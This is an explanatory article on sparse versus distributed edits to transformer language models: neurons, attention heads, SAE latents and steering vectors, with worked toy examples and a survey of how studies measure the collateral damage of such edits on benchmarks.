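# Sparse and distributed edits to language model internals, and the damage they do elsewhere

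## The parts of a language model that can be edited

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and its activations, which are numbers the network computes from each input text. An edit changes some of these numbers to alter one behaviour or one fact.

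Suppose a company's chat model agrees with users too readily. The company wants the model to contradict people when they are wrong, without changing anything else, such as its fluency, its knowledge of chemistry or its refusals of dangerous requests. An engineer with access to the model's internals could change a few components that seem to matter most for agreement by a large amount, or shift thousands of numbers slightly in a pattern associated with disagreement. Either approach might fix the problem, and either might damage an unrelated ability such as long division. For one family of edits, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asks how far one can push a model before the intervention does too much damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, count limiting unintended changes as part of what makes such an edit effective. Comparing the two approaches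 requires knowing what the components are.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. A stack of layers updates the vector at each token position, one layer after another. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To produce a whole answer, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

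Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that runs through the layers the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. If $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the stream at one token position after layer $i$, and $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, then

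$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}.$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and later layers take all their input from it. A change to the stream at layer 10 can therefore affect every computation from layer 11 onwards.

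An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head compares the stream at that position with the stream at the same and all earlier positions, and gives each of those positions $j$ a weight $a_{i,j}$. The weights sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, \mathbf{x}_j W_V W_O,$$

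where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the stream at position $j$. Each head uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine the weights $a_{i,j}$, that is, where the information comes from. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again. A type of head known as an induction head puts its weight on the token that followed the first "Aunt", and so makes "Sally" a likely next word. Since the block's output is a plain sum over heads, an engineer can drop one head's term and leave the other terms in that layer exactly as they were.

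The feed-forward block handles each token position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of that vector, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries after the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block's output as a sum over neurons:

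$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_u n_u\, \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{in},u}).$$

Each neuron $u$ has an input vector, which detects a pattern, and an output vector, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to how well the pattern matched. Doubling $n_u$ doubles the neuron's contribution at that token, and setting $n_u$ to zero removes it. Several methods for editing facts treat the block as a memory, with input vectors as keys and output vectors as the stored values.

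Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. Strictly, a neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate activations in a feed-forward block, and Ferrando and colleagues use "unit" or "dimension" for individual values anywhere else. But *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, which is the width of its residual stream. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) extends the word to rows and columns of the attention matrices. An edit to "ten neurons" can therefore be a quite different intervention from one paper to another.

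Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, illustrates the sizes. The per-layer figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the totals are those figures multiplied by the model's 32 layers.

| Part | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 4,096 | one stream, shared by all layers |
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |

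Raj lists the same depth, width and number of heads for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later version of the model. A head is much larger than a neuron. In this model a neuron has two input vectors instead of one, because the feed-forward block multiplies two projections of the stream together. With its one output vector, a neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 of the model's eight billion weights. The 32 heads in a layer share eight sets of key and value matrices, four heads to a set, so changing the value matrix of one head also changes three others. An engineer can avoid this by scaling the head's output at run time instead.

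### Changing activations and changing weights

An activation edit takes place while the model runs. The engineer attaches code, usually called a hook, to a point in the network, where it intercepts the vector, changes it and passes it on. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library whose hooks let researchers store, modify, remove or replace activations. The weights do not change, so detaching the hook restores the original model. The engineer can also change the strength of the edit between requests, or apply it only at some token positions.

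A weight edit changes the model's stored numbers. It needs no extra code at run time, and anyone who loads the edited copy gets the change on every text until someone restores the old values. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, also changes weights, usually a great many of them. The weight edits worth comparing with activation edits are narrower, and often change only one matrix or a few.

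Some edits to activations are equivalent to edits to weights. Setting a neuron's activation to zero at every token has the same effect as replacing its output vector with zeros in the weights, as the sum over neurons above shows. Adding a fixed vector to the stream after a layer, at every position, is the same as adding a constant term to that layer's output. An edit that applies only while the model writes its answer, and not while it reads the user's question, has no such simple counterpart in the weights. The two kinds of edit therefore differ mainly in how long they last and how selectively they can be applied, and they do the same damage when they change the computation in the same way.

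Researchers edit language models for a few purposes. Steering is meant to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal. Concept erasure is meant to remove one kind of information from the activations, such as the gender of the person a text describes, so that later computation cannot use it. Fact editing is meant to replace one stored association with another, so that a model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris places it in Rome, however the user words the question. Steering mostly changes activations, fact editing mostly changes weights, and erasure methods exist for both.

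### Directions and features

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, and there is no guarantee that a concept such as flattery has a part to itself. A common working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as

$$\mathbf{h}(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, \mathbf{w}_j,$$

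where $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation vector for text $x$ and $\rho_j(x)$ measures some property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Such a property is a feature, and $\mathbf{w}_j$, scaled to length one, is its direction. If the hypothesis holds, adding a multiple of the direction to the stream should make the model behave as though the text had more of the property. A direction usually has nonzero weight on almost every coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates and the weight spread evenly, each one would be about 1/64, so an edit of length one moves every coordinate by less than two hundredths.

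Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole residual stream were rotated, and the matrices that connect to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. They therefore say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives its individual coordinates no special status. Feed-forward neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a reason to expect individual neurons to be more meaningful than individual coordinates of the stream. It also means that aSmall set of stream coordinates may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of basis, whereas a small set of neurons is a real feature of the model.

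A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a model may well need more features than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, it gives a positive reading along its own direction and negative readings along the other two. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero then recovers all three values exactly from two numbers. If all three features are present in equal strength, their vectors cancel and the values can't be recovered. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

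Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, and switching off one of these neurons to remove one feature will affect the others. But neurons can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as features. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Researchers disagree about how much polysemanticity counts against working with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accept that concepts need not line up with neurons, but reject the common view that neurons are therefore a poor basis for tracing what a model computes.

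A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the overlapping features. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by an encoder and a decoder,

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

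The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a far longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and nonzero entries in the list, so each activation is rebuilt as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope hold between about 16,000 and a million directions, for activation vectors of a few thousand coordinates. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model actually uses, because training doesn't guarantee that the two match. To edit with an SAE, an engineer picks one latent, raises or lowers its value, and adds the corresponding multiple of its dictionary direction to the activations. Changing this one latent usually changes nearly every coordinate of the activation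 vector.

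## What makes an edit sparse or distributed

Whether an edit is sparse depends on the basis, meaning the set of vectors used to describe the edit. For example, raising one SAE latent is a sparse edit when counted in latents but a dense one when counted in coordinates of the residual stream.

Suppose an edit changes the vector at one token from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$. Given a set of vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_n$, write

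$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \sum_j c_j\, \mathbf{b}_j.$$

The support of the edit is the set of $j$ for which $c_j$ is not zero. Its size is a number of stream coordinates if the $\mathbf{b}_j$ are the axes of the stream, of neurons if they are the output vectors of a feed-forward block's neurons, and of latents if they are the decoder directions of an SAE. In the neuron case, $c_j$ is the change in neuron $j$'s activation.

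### From one neuron to every coordinate

Recall that a feed-forward block's output is a sum over neurons, $\mathbf{y} = \sum_i h_i \mathbf{w}_i$, with $h_i$ now standing for a neuron's activation and $\mathbf{w}_i$ for its output vector. If an engineer multiplies $h_i$ by $\alpha$ and leaves the other neurons alone, the output becomes

$$\mathbf{y}' = \alpha h_i \mathbf{w}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_j \mathbf{w}_j = \mathbf{y} + (\alpha - 1)\, h_i\, \mathbf{w}_i.$$

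Editing one neuron adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}_i$ to what the block would otherwise add to the stream. Since $\mathbf{w}_i$ generally has nonzero weight on every coordinate, the edit is dense in the stream, though it lies along one direction.

A toy model with three stream coordinates and three neurons illustrates this. Let the output vectors be $\mathbf{w}_1 = (2, -1, 2)$, $\mathbf{w}_2 = (1, 2, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w}_3 = (0, 1, -1)$, and let the activations at some token be 2, 1 and 3. The block's output is $2\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2 + 3\mathbf{w}_3 = (5, 3, 1)$. Multiplying the first activation by 1.5 gives $3\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2 + 3\mathbf{w}_3 = (7, 2, 3)$. The output changes by $(2, -1, 2)$, so all three coordinates change.

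At this token, the edit changes the stream in the same way as a steering vector $(2, -1, 2)$. At other tokens, the steering vector still adds $(2, -1, 2)$, but scaling the first neuron's activation adds $(4, -2, 4)$ where the activation is 4 and nothing where it is zero. This difference comes from multiplying the activation, not from using a neuron. If the engineer instead adds 1 to the neuron's activation at every token, the edit has the same effect as the steering vector.

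Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call each term $h_i \mathbf{w}_i$ a sub-update. They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose stream has 768 coordinates and whose 12 layers each have 3,072 neurons, and traced how sub-updates affect the probabilities of tokens in its vocabulary. If the outputs of later layers stay the same, adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the stream multiplies the probability of each token $w$ by $\exp(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v})$, where $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the token's row in the final matrix, before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A change to one neuron therefore shifts the odds of almost every token, but by very different amounts. One GPT-2 output vector they examined most strongly promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and also "burgers"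 and "sushi".

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that the same algebra applies wherever a matrix multiplies a vector. The product is a sum of the matrix's columns, weighted by the vector's entries. So changing one coordinate of an attention head's output, before the output matrix is applied, adds a multiple of one column of that matrix to the residual stream. *RACE* (2026) calls these coordinates "attention neurons", which is one source of the confusion over the word "neuron".

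### Counting one edit in three bases

We now add an SAE to the toy model. Its four dictionary directions are $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0, -1, 0)$, $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$, each scaled to length one. The neuron edit $(2, -1, 2)$ equals $2(1, 0, 1) + (0, -1, 0)$, so it takes two latents. The table gives the smallest support of this edit and two others.

| Change to the stream | Neurons | Stream coordinates | Latents |
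|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, -1, 2)$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The three counts rank the edits in three different orders. For instance, producing $(1, 0, 0)$ from the neurons would require changing their activations by 2/3, −1/3 and 4/3.

The table needs the word "smallest" because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions offers many ways to write the same vector. The edit $(2, -1, 2)$ is also $(1, -1, 0)$ plus $(1, 0, 2)$, and there are infinitely many versions that use all four directions. The same problem arises with neurons in real models, because they outnumber the stream's coordinates. Researchers therefore have to search for the version with the fewest directions. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses gradient descent to search for a combination of decoder directions that points nearly the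 same way as the target vector and has few nonzero coefficients. The number of directions needed depends on how much error the researcher tolerates.

An engineer who builds a steering vector from latents already knows how many it uses. A baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) takes the difference in mean latent values between two sets of texts, keeps a few of the largest and smallest entries, sets the rest to zero and decodes the result into a steering vector. An unedited activation vector is also sparse in one basis and dense in another. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have 16,384 latents per layer, of which roughly 100 are active at a time.

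In a real model, the choice of basis can greatly change the count. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form ("The parents are", not "The parents is") with every other unit fixed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, one matrix multiplication later. With a better way of ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough, roughly as few as with SAE latents.

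Counting nonzero entries also gives large and tiny entries equal weight. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a steering vector for refusal kept most of its effect with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left.

### Why the number of stream coordinates means little

Of the three counts, the number of stream coordinates is the hardest to interpret, because the stream has no privileged basis. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the rotation explicitly. Take a feed-forward block with input matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and output matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, choose any rotation $Q$, and replace

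$$\mathbf{x} \to Q\mathbf{x}, \qquad W_{\mathrm{in}} \to W_{\mathrm{in}} Q^\top, \qquad W_{\mathrm{out}} \to Q\, W_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The factor $Q^\top$ cancels $Q$ before the nonlinear function, so the neurons have the same activations as in the original model. The new output matrix then rotates the block's output to match the rotated stream. An edit $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the original model corresponds to the edit $Q\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the rotated copy.

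The normalisation step before each block could break this. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction with equal weight on every axis. The RMSNorm used in Llama models only divides by the vector's length and scales each coordinate, and an engineer can move those scales into the neighbouring weights.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama 2 models in this way for an unrelated purpose. They wanted to store activations in four bits, which a few coordinates with extreme values made difficult. They used a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, each entry is ±1/64, so an edit of length one to a single coordinate of the original model becomes an edit of ±1/64 to all 4,096 coordinates of the rotated model. Both models produce the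 same text, and the edit has the same side effects in both, so the number of stream coordinates an edit changes can't be what determines its collateral damage.

In practice, a few coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with 1,280 stream coordinates and found extreme values on 20 to 60 of them in a typical layer. If features lay along random directions, each would spread thinly over the coordinates and such outliers would be very unlikely. Yet a random rotation of all the matrices barely changed the model's loss, so the model does not depend on the original axes. Elhage et al. suspect that the training algorithm, Adam, causes the outliers because it rescales its updates one coordinate at a time, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats that explanation. A search over stream coordinates may well find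 a few that matter a great deal, but probably more because of how Adam trained the model than because the architecture needs them.

### Rank, norm and surface

Three other properties often get mixed up with support. The rank of an edit is the number of independent directions in which it can move the vector at a given point in the network, taken over all inputs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use weight changes of rank one, which have the form

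$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \mathbf{u}\mathbf{k}^\top, \qquad \Delta W\, \mathbf{h} = \lambda\, (\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{h})\, \mathbf{u}.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ sets the direction of the shift, while $\mathbf{k}$ determines which inputs trigger it and how strongly. In the toy model, setting $\lambda = 1$, $\mathbf{u} = (2, -1, 2)$ and $\mathbf{k} = (1, 2, -1)$ changes all nine entries of the output matrix. With activations 2, 1 and 3, this edit shifts the output by $(2, -1, 2)$, just as scaling the first neuron by 1.5 did. With activations 2, 1 and 1, it shifts the output three times as far, while scaling the first neuron shifts it by the same amount as before. The fact-editing method ROME also makes a rank-one change.

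An edit with larger support can have lower rank. A steering vector with 4,096 nonzero entries has rank one, while scaling 200 neurons can move the residual stream along 200 directions, in proportions that vary from token to token. Scaling a single attention head in Llama 3 8B can move the stream along as many as 128 directions, because the head's output has 128 coordinates before the output matrix maps it into the stream.

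The norm of an edit is its size, the length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Multiplying the toy neuron by 11 instead of 1.5 raises the length of the shift from 3 to 60 but leaves its support and rank unchanged. Activations tend to grow with depth, as Feng and colleagues note, so the length is more informative as a fraction of the length of the vector being edited. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore measures size as the relative change in the residual stream per token.

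The surface of an edit is the set of layers, components and token positions where it acts. Luo and colleagues warn that two edits can have the same total size even when one is confined to a single layer and the other is spread thinly across all layers. They also treat the subspace an edit lies in as a separate property to match.

These measures apply to weight edits too, because a change $\Delta W$ shifts the matrix's output by $\Delta W\,\mathbf{h}$ at every token. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far an activation edit can imitate a weight edit in a feed-forward block. For small changes, shifting the block's input has the same form as changing its input matrices, but imitating a change to the output matrix requires a shift after the block. The imitation is limited because a linear map applied to the stream after the block acts on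 both the old stream and the block's new output, while a change to the block's weights affects only the new output.

### Harder cases

The table applies the four measures to edits of Llama 3 8B, taking every vector to be dense in the stream's coordinates.

| Edit | Support | Rank | Norm at a token | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale one neuron | 1 neuron | 1 | varies with the neuron's activation | one layer, all tokens |
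| Add a fixed amount to one SAE latent | 1 latent | 1 | fixed | one layer, all tokens |
| Rank-one change to a feed-forward output matrix | about 59 million weights | 1 | varies with the input | one layer, all tokens |
| Add a vector at one layer | 4,096 stream coordinates | 1 | fixed | one layer, all tokens |
| Add the same vector at every layer | 4,096 stream coordinates per layer | 1 per layer | fixed at each layer | 32 layers, all tokens |
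| Add a vector at half the tokens | 4,096 stream coordinates | 1 | fixed or zero | one layer, half the tokens |

An edit whose support is one latent by construction may show changes in several latents when the edited vector is encoded again. Dictionary directions overlap, so a push along one also raises the reading along its neighbours, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. In the toy dictionary, adding one unit along $(1, 0, 1)$ raises the reading along $(1, 0, 2)$ by 0.95 and along $(1, -1, 0)$ by 0.5. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes features in dense neighbourhoods as recruiting nearby directions in this way.

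The total size of an edit that adds a vector at every layer depends on how the lengths are combined. Suppose one edit adds a vector of length 8 at one layer, and another adds a vector in the same direction with length 0.25 at each of 32 layers. The lengths sum to 8 in both cases. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the second edit also builds up to 8 by the last layer, unless the layers in between cancel or amplify it. But if a researcher totals the lengths as the square root of the sum of squares, the second edit can add about 1.4 at each layer for the same total of 8, and the additions build up to about 45. Two edits of "equal total norm" can therefore differ several-fold in how far they move the stream by the last layer.

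"Sparse" can also mean that an edit acts at only some tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) add $m_t \alpha \mathbf{v}$ at token $t$, where $m_t$ is randomly 0 or 1. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ combines a few SAE directions, so the edit is sparse in tokens and latents but dense in residual stream coordinates. "Distributed" is just as ambiguous. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use it for edits to a few coordinates of attention-head outputs, scattered over many layers.

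### What remains of the contrast

Once an edit has reached the residual stream, a change to one neuron differs from a steering vector along that neuron's output vector only in how its size varies from token to token. The main difference is in what the engineer can choose beforehand. Changing a neuron's activation limits the engineer to one of the 14,336 output directions that training gave each layer of Llama 3 8B, while a steering vector can point in any direction. Scaling a neuron also makes the size of the shift depend on the neuron's own activation, whereas a fixed vector acts even where it is irrelevant to the text. An edit can have one of these restrictions without the other. In Sun and colleagues' method, one kind of edit adds a steering direction to a single neuron's output vector, so the engineer can choose any direction but the neuron's activation still controls the size. If sparse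 edits do less collateral damage, one or both restrictions are a likelier reason than the number of units edited.

A sparse edit changes only a few units in a named basis, such as ten neurons, ten heads or ten latents. A distributed edit moves the residual stream along one or a few directions, with nonzero weight on most coordinates, and its designer did not build it from a small set of such units. A steering vector made from ten latents is sparse in the dictionary, even though it is dense in the stream. An edit that acts at many layers or tokens has a wide surface, whether it is sparse or distributed.

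## How collateral damage is measured

Researchers measure collateral damage by running a model with and without an edit on tests that the edit should not affect, and comparing the results. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides these tests into three kinds. General tests cover fluency and unrelated abilities, control tests cover behaviour close to the target, and robustness tests check whether the model keeps that nearby behaviour when prompts are unusual or hostile. If a company edits its chat model to flatter users less, a general test might check that the model can still do long division. A control test would check that it still agrees with users who are right, and a robustness test would check that it still does so when those users are rude.

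Goyal and Daumé say that most steering papers run only general tests. In their own experiments, those tests showed almost no damage, but related behaviour got much worse under hostile prompts.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

The cheapest general tests need only ordinary text, such as encyclopaedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right).$$

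A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If an edit makes every correct token 10% less likely, perplexity rises from 10 to 11.1.

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole distribution. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ is the edited model's, then

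$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

which researchers average over many positions. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the original model, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after the edit. If the text continues with the first token, perplexity does not change at all, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

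KL divergence measures change, which isn't always damage. An edit that makes a model use "large" more often than "big" raises the divergence without making the model any worse. On prompts that bring out the target behaviour, part of the divergence is the intended effect of the edit.

Both measures are usually computed on text the model didn't write, so they can miss small errors that build up from one token to the next when it writes its own answer. Goyal and Daumé therefore compute perplexity on the steered model's answers. But a model stuck repeating one phrase can have very low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict.

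### Benchmarks and judges

Tests of particular abilities use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The table lists the most common ones in work on steering.

| Ability or behaviour | Test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | another language model as judge | how natural the answer reads, from 0 to 2 |
| Relevance to the instruction | another language model as judge | whether the answer is on the topic of the request, from 0 to 2 |
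| Exact instruction following | IFEval | share of prompts where a program confirms that the answer meets every stated requirement |
| Knowledge | MMLU | accuracy on multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects |
| Mathematical reasoning | GSM8K, MATH | share of correct final answers, on school word problems (GSM8K) or competition problems (MATH) |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE | average score over eight tasks |
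| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | how often the model picks a true statement over a common misconception |
| Social bias | BBQ | how far answers about people follow stereotypes |
| Refusals | JailbreakBench | share of harmful requests the model answers, and share of harmless ones it refuses |

How researchers run a benchmark affects what damage it can detect. Yang and colleagues score MMLU, TruthfulQA and BBQ from the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so the model doesn't write anything. An edit that turns long answers into nonsense could leave those scores unchanged. On MATH and IFEval, they let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, so errors can accumulate.

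Fluency scores depend on the judge. Yang and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with instructions from an earlier benchmark, AxBench. In a check for AxBench, five people rated steered answers. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.58 and with one another's at 0.57. So the judge is about as reliable as one person, which is good enough for averages over thousands of answers but not for single answers.

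Tests that stop after one reply can also miss damage. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model with access to software tools correctly decides to use one, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a form of steering scored 42.0% on this first decision and ordinary prompting scored 40.5%. But on the follow-up, steering scored 16.3%, below prompting at 24.5%.

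### Averages and local losses

Most of these scores are averages, and an average can barely change even when one ability collapses. Suppose a benchmark has 50 subjects with 100 four-option questions each, and a model answers 70% correctly in every subject. An edit reduces the model to guessing in chemistry, where its score falls to 25%, and changes nothing else. The overall score falls only from 70% to 69.1%. If the edit also raises the score in each of the other 49 subjects by one percentage point, the overall score instead rises to 70.1%.

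Perplexity can hide a loss in the same way. If one token in a hundred belongs to a passage on chemistry, and an edit makes the correct tokens there one-seventh as likely, perplexity over the whole text rises only from 10 to 10.2.

Small test sets also make damage harder to detect. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, which used 500 questions each, one edit lowered a model's MMLU score from 55% to 48%, but the drop was not statistically significant. A paper that reports "no significant loss" may therefore have missed a fairly large one. Reporting scores by subject, with error bars, would help, but each score would rest on fewer questions.

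### Damage at different strengths

The damage also depends on the strength of the edit. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied an edit that adds $\alpha \mathbf{v}$ to the activations, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. They proved, for a simplified model, that as $\alpha$ grows, most tokens first gain probability and then lose it. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there may be a useful range of strengths in which the model favours related tokens but has not yet put nearly all its probability on a handful of them. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. The peaks also vary between prompts, so the same $\alpha$ can be too weak for one question and too strong for another.

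If researchers compare two methods at only one strength each, the one they set lower may look safer. In SteerScope, released in October 2026, Yang and colleagues addressed this by plotting each adjustable method's side effects against its target effect at up to 14 strengths. They evaluated 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, two small chat models from Google. Nineteen of the methods steer activations. The other four are baselines: two ways of prompting, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only small added matrices.

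The target in SteerScope is one of 500 concepts, which the model should work into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge scores how clearly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. This score is the first of 15 metrics. Eleven more measure side effects, using the tests in the table above except GSM8K. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples the method gets.

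For each side-effect metric $j$, Yang and colleagues take the loss relative to the unedited model and divide it by the metric's range to get $d_j$. A negative $d_j$ is an improvement. The composite side effect is the plain average,

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j,$$

so $D = 0.10$ means an average loss of ten percentage points of each metric's range.

On both models, every activation-steering method that had a larger target effect than prompting also had larger composite side effects. One such method, A-PSR, applies learned directions at every layer and adjusts their strength at each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with composite side effects of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger model, with composite side effects of 0.12. For most adjustable methods, the side effects grew with the target effect.

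A model that has to bring up bridges in an answer about tax will drift off the subject, so the task itself causes some loss of relevance. But the loss can be small. On 50 of the concepts, with the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate steering vectors, raised the concept score by only 0.79 and lowered relevance by 0.34.

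Because $D$ is an average, it can hide a large loss on one metric. An edit that worsens one metric by half its range and leaves the other ten unchanged has $D = 0.045$, the same as an edit that worsens all eleven by 4.5 points. Weighting the metrics equally is also a choice, so Yang and colleagues recomputed $D$ with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly, no other method beat prompting on both target effect and side effects in more than 99.8% of the draws. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that figure dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. The finding is therefore solid, though a little less so for readers who care about only a few of the metrics.

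Weak steering sometimes raised MMLU accuracy on the smaller model, and reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. So the change depended on the concept and wasn't just an effect of disturbing the activations slightly.

Side effects also grew when the prompts were in other languages, so testing only in English can understate them. Yang and colleagues kept each method's strength fixed and switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, 13 methods had a clear effect in English, including the prompting and fine-tuning baselines. In the other languages, 11 of them reduced the responses' relevance to the instruction more than they had in English. HyperSteer's target effect stayed at 0.80, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45.

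### Behaviours that move together

A model can keep its test scores and still drift in its opinions, manners or biases. *SteeringSafety*, first released as *SteeringControl*, is a benchmark for this drift. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used it to test five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The goals were to suppress refusals and to reduce two kinds of factual error and two kinds of social bias. After steering for one goal, they measured the other behaviors covered by the benchmark's 18 datasets.

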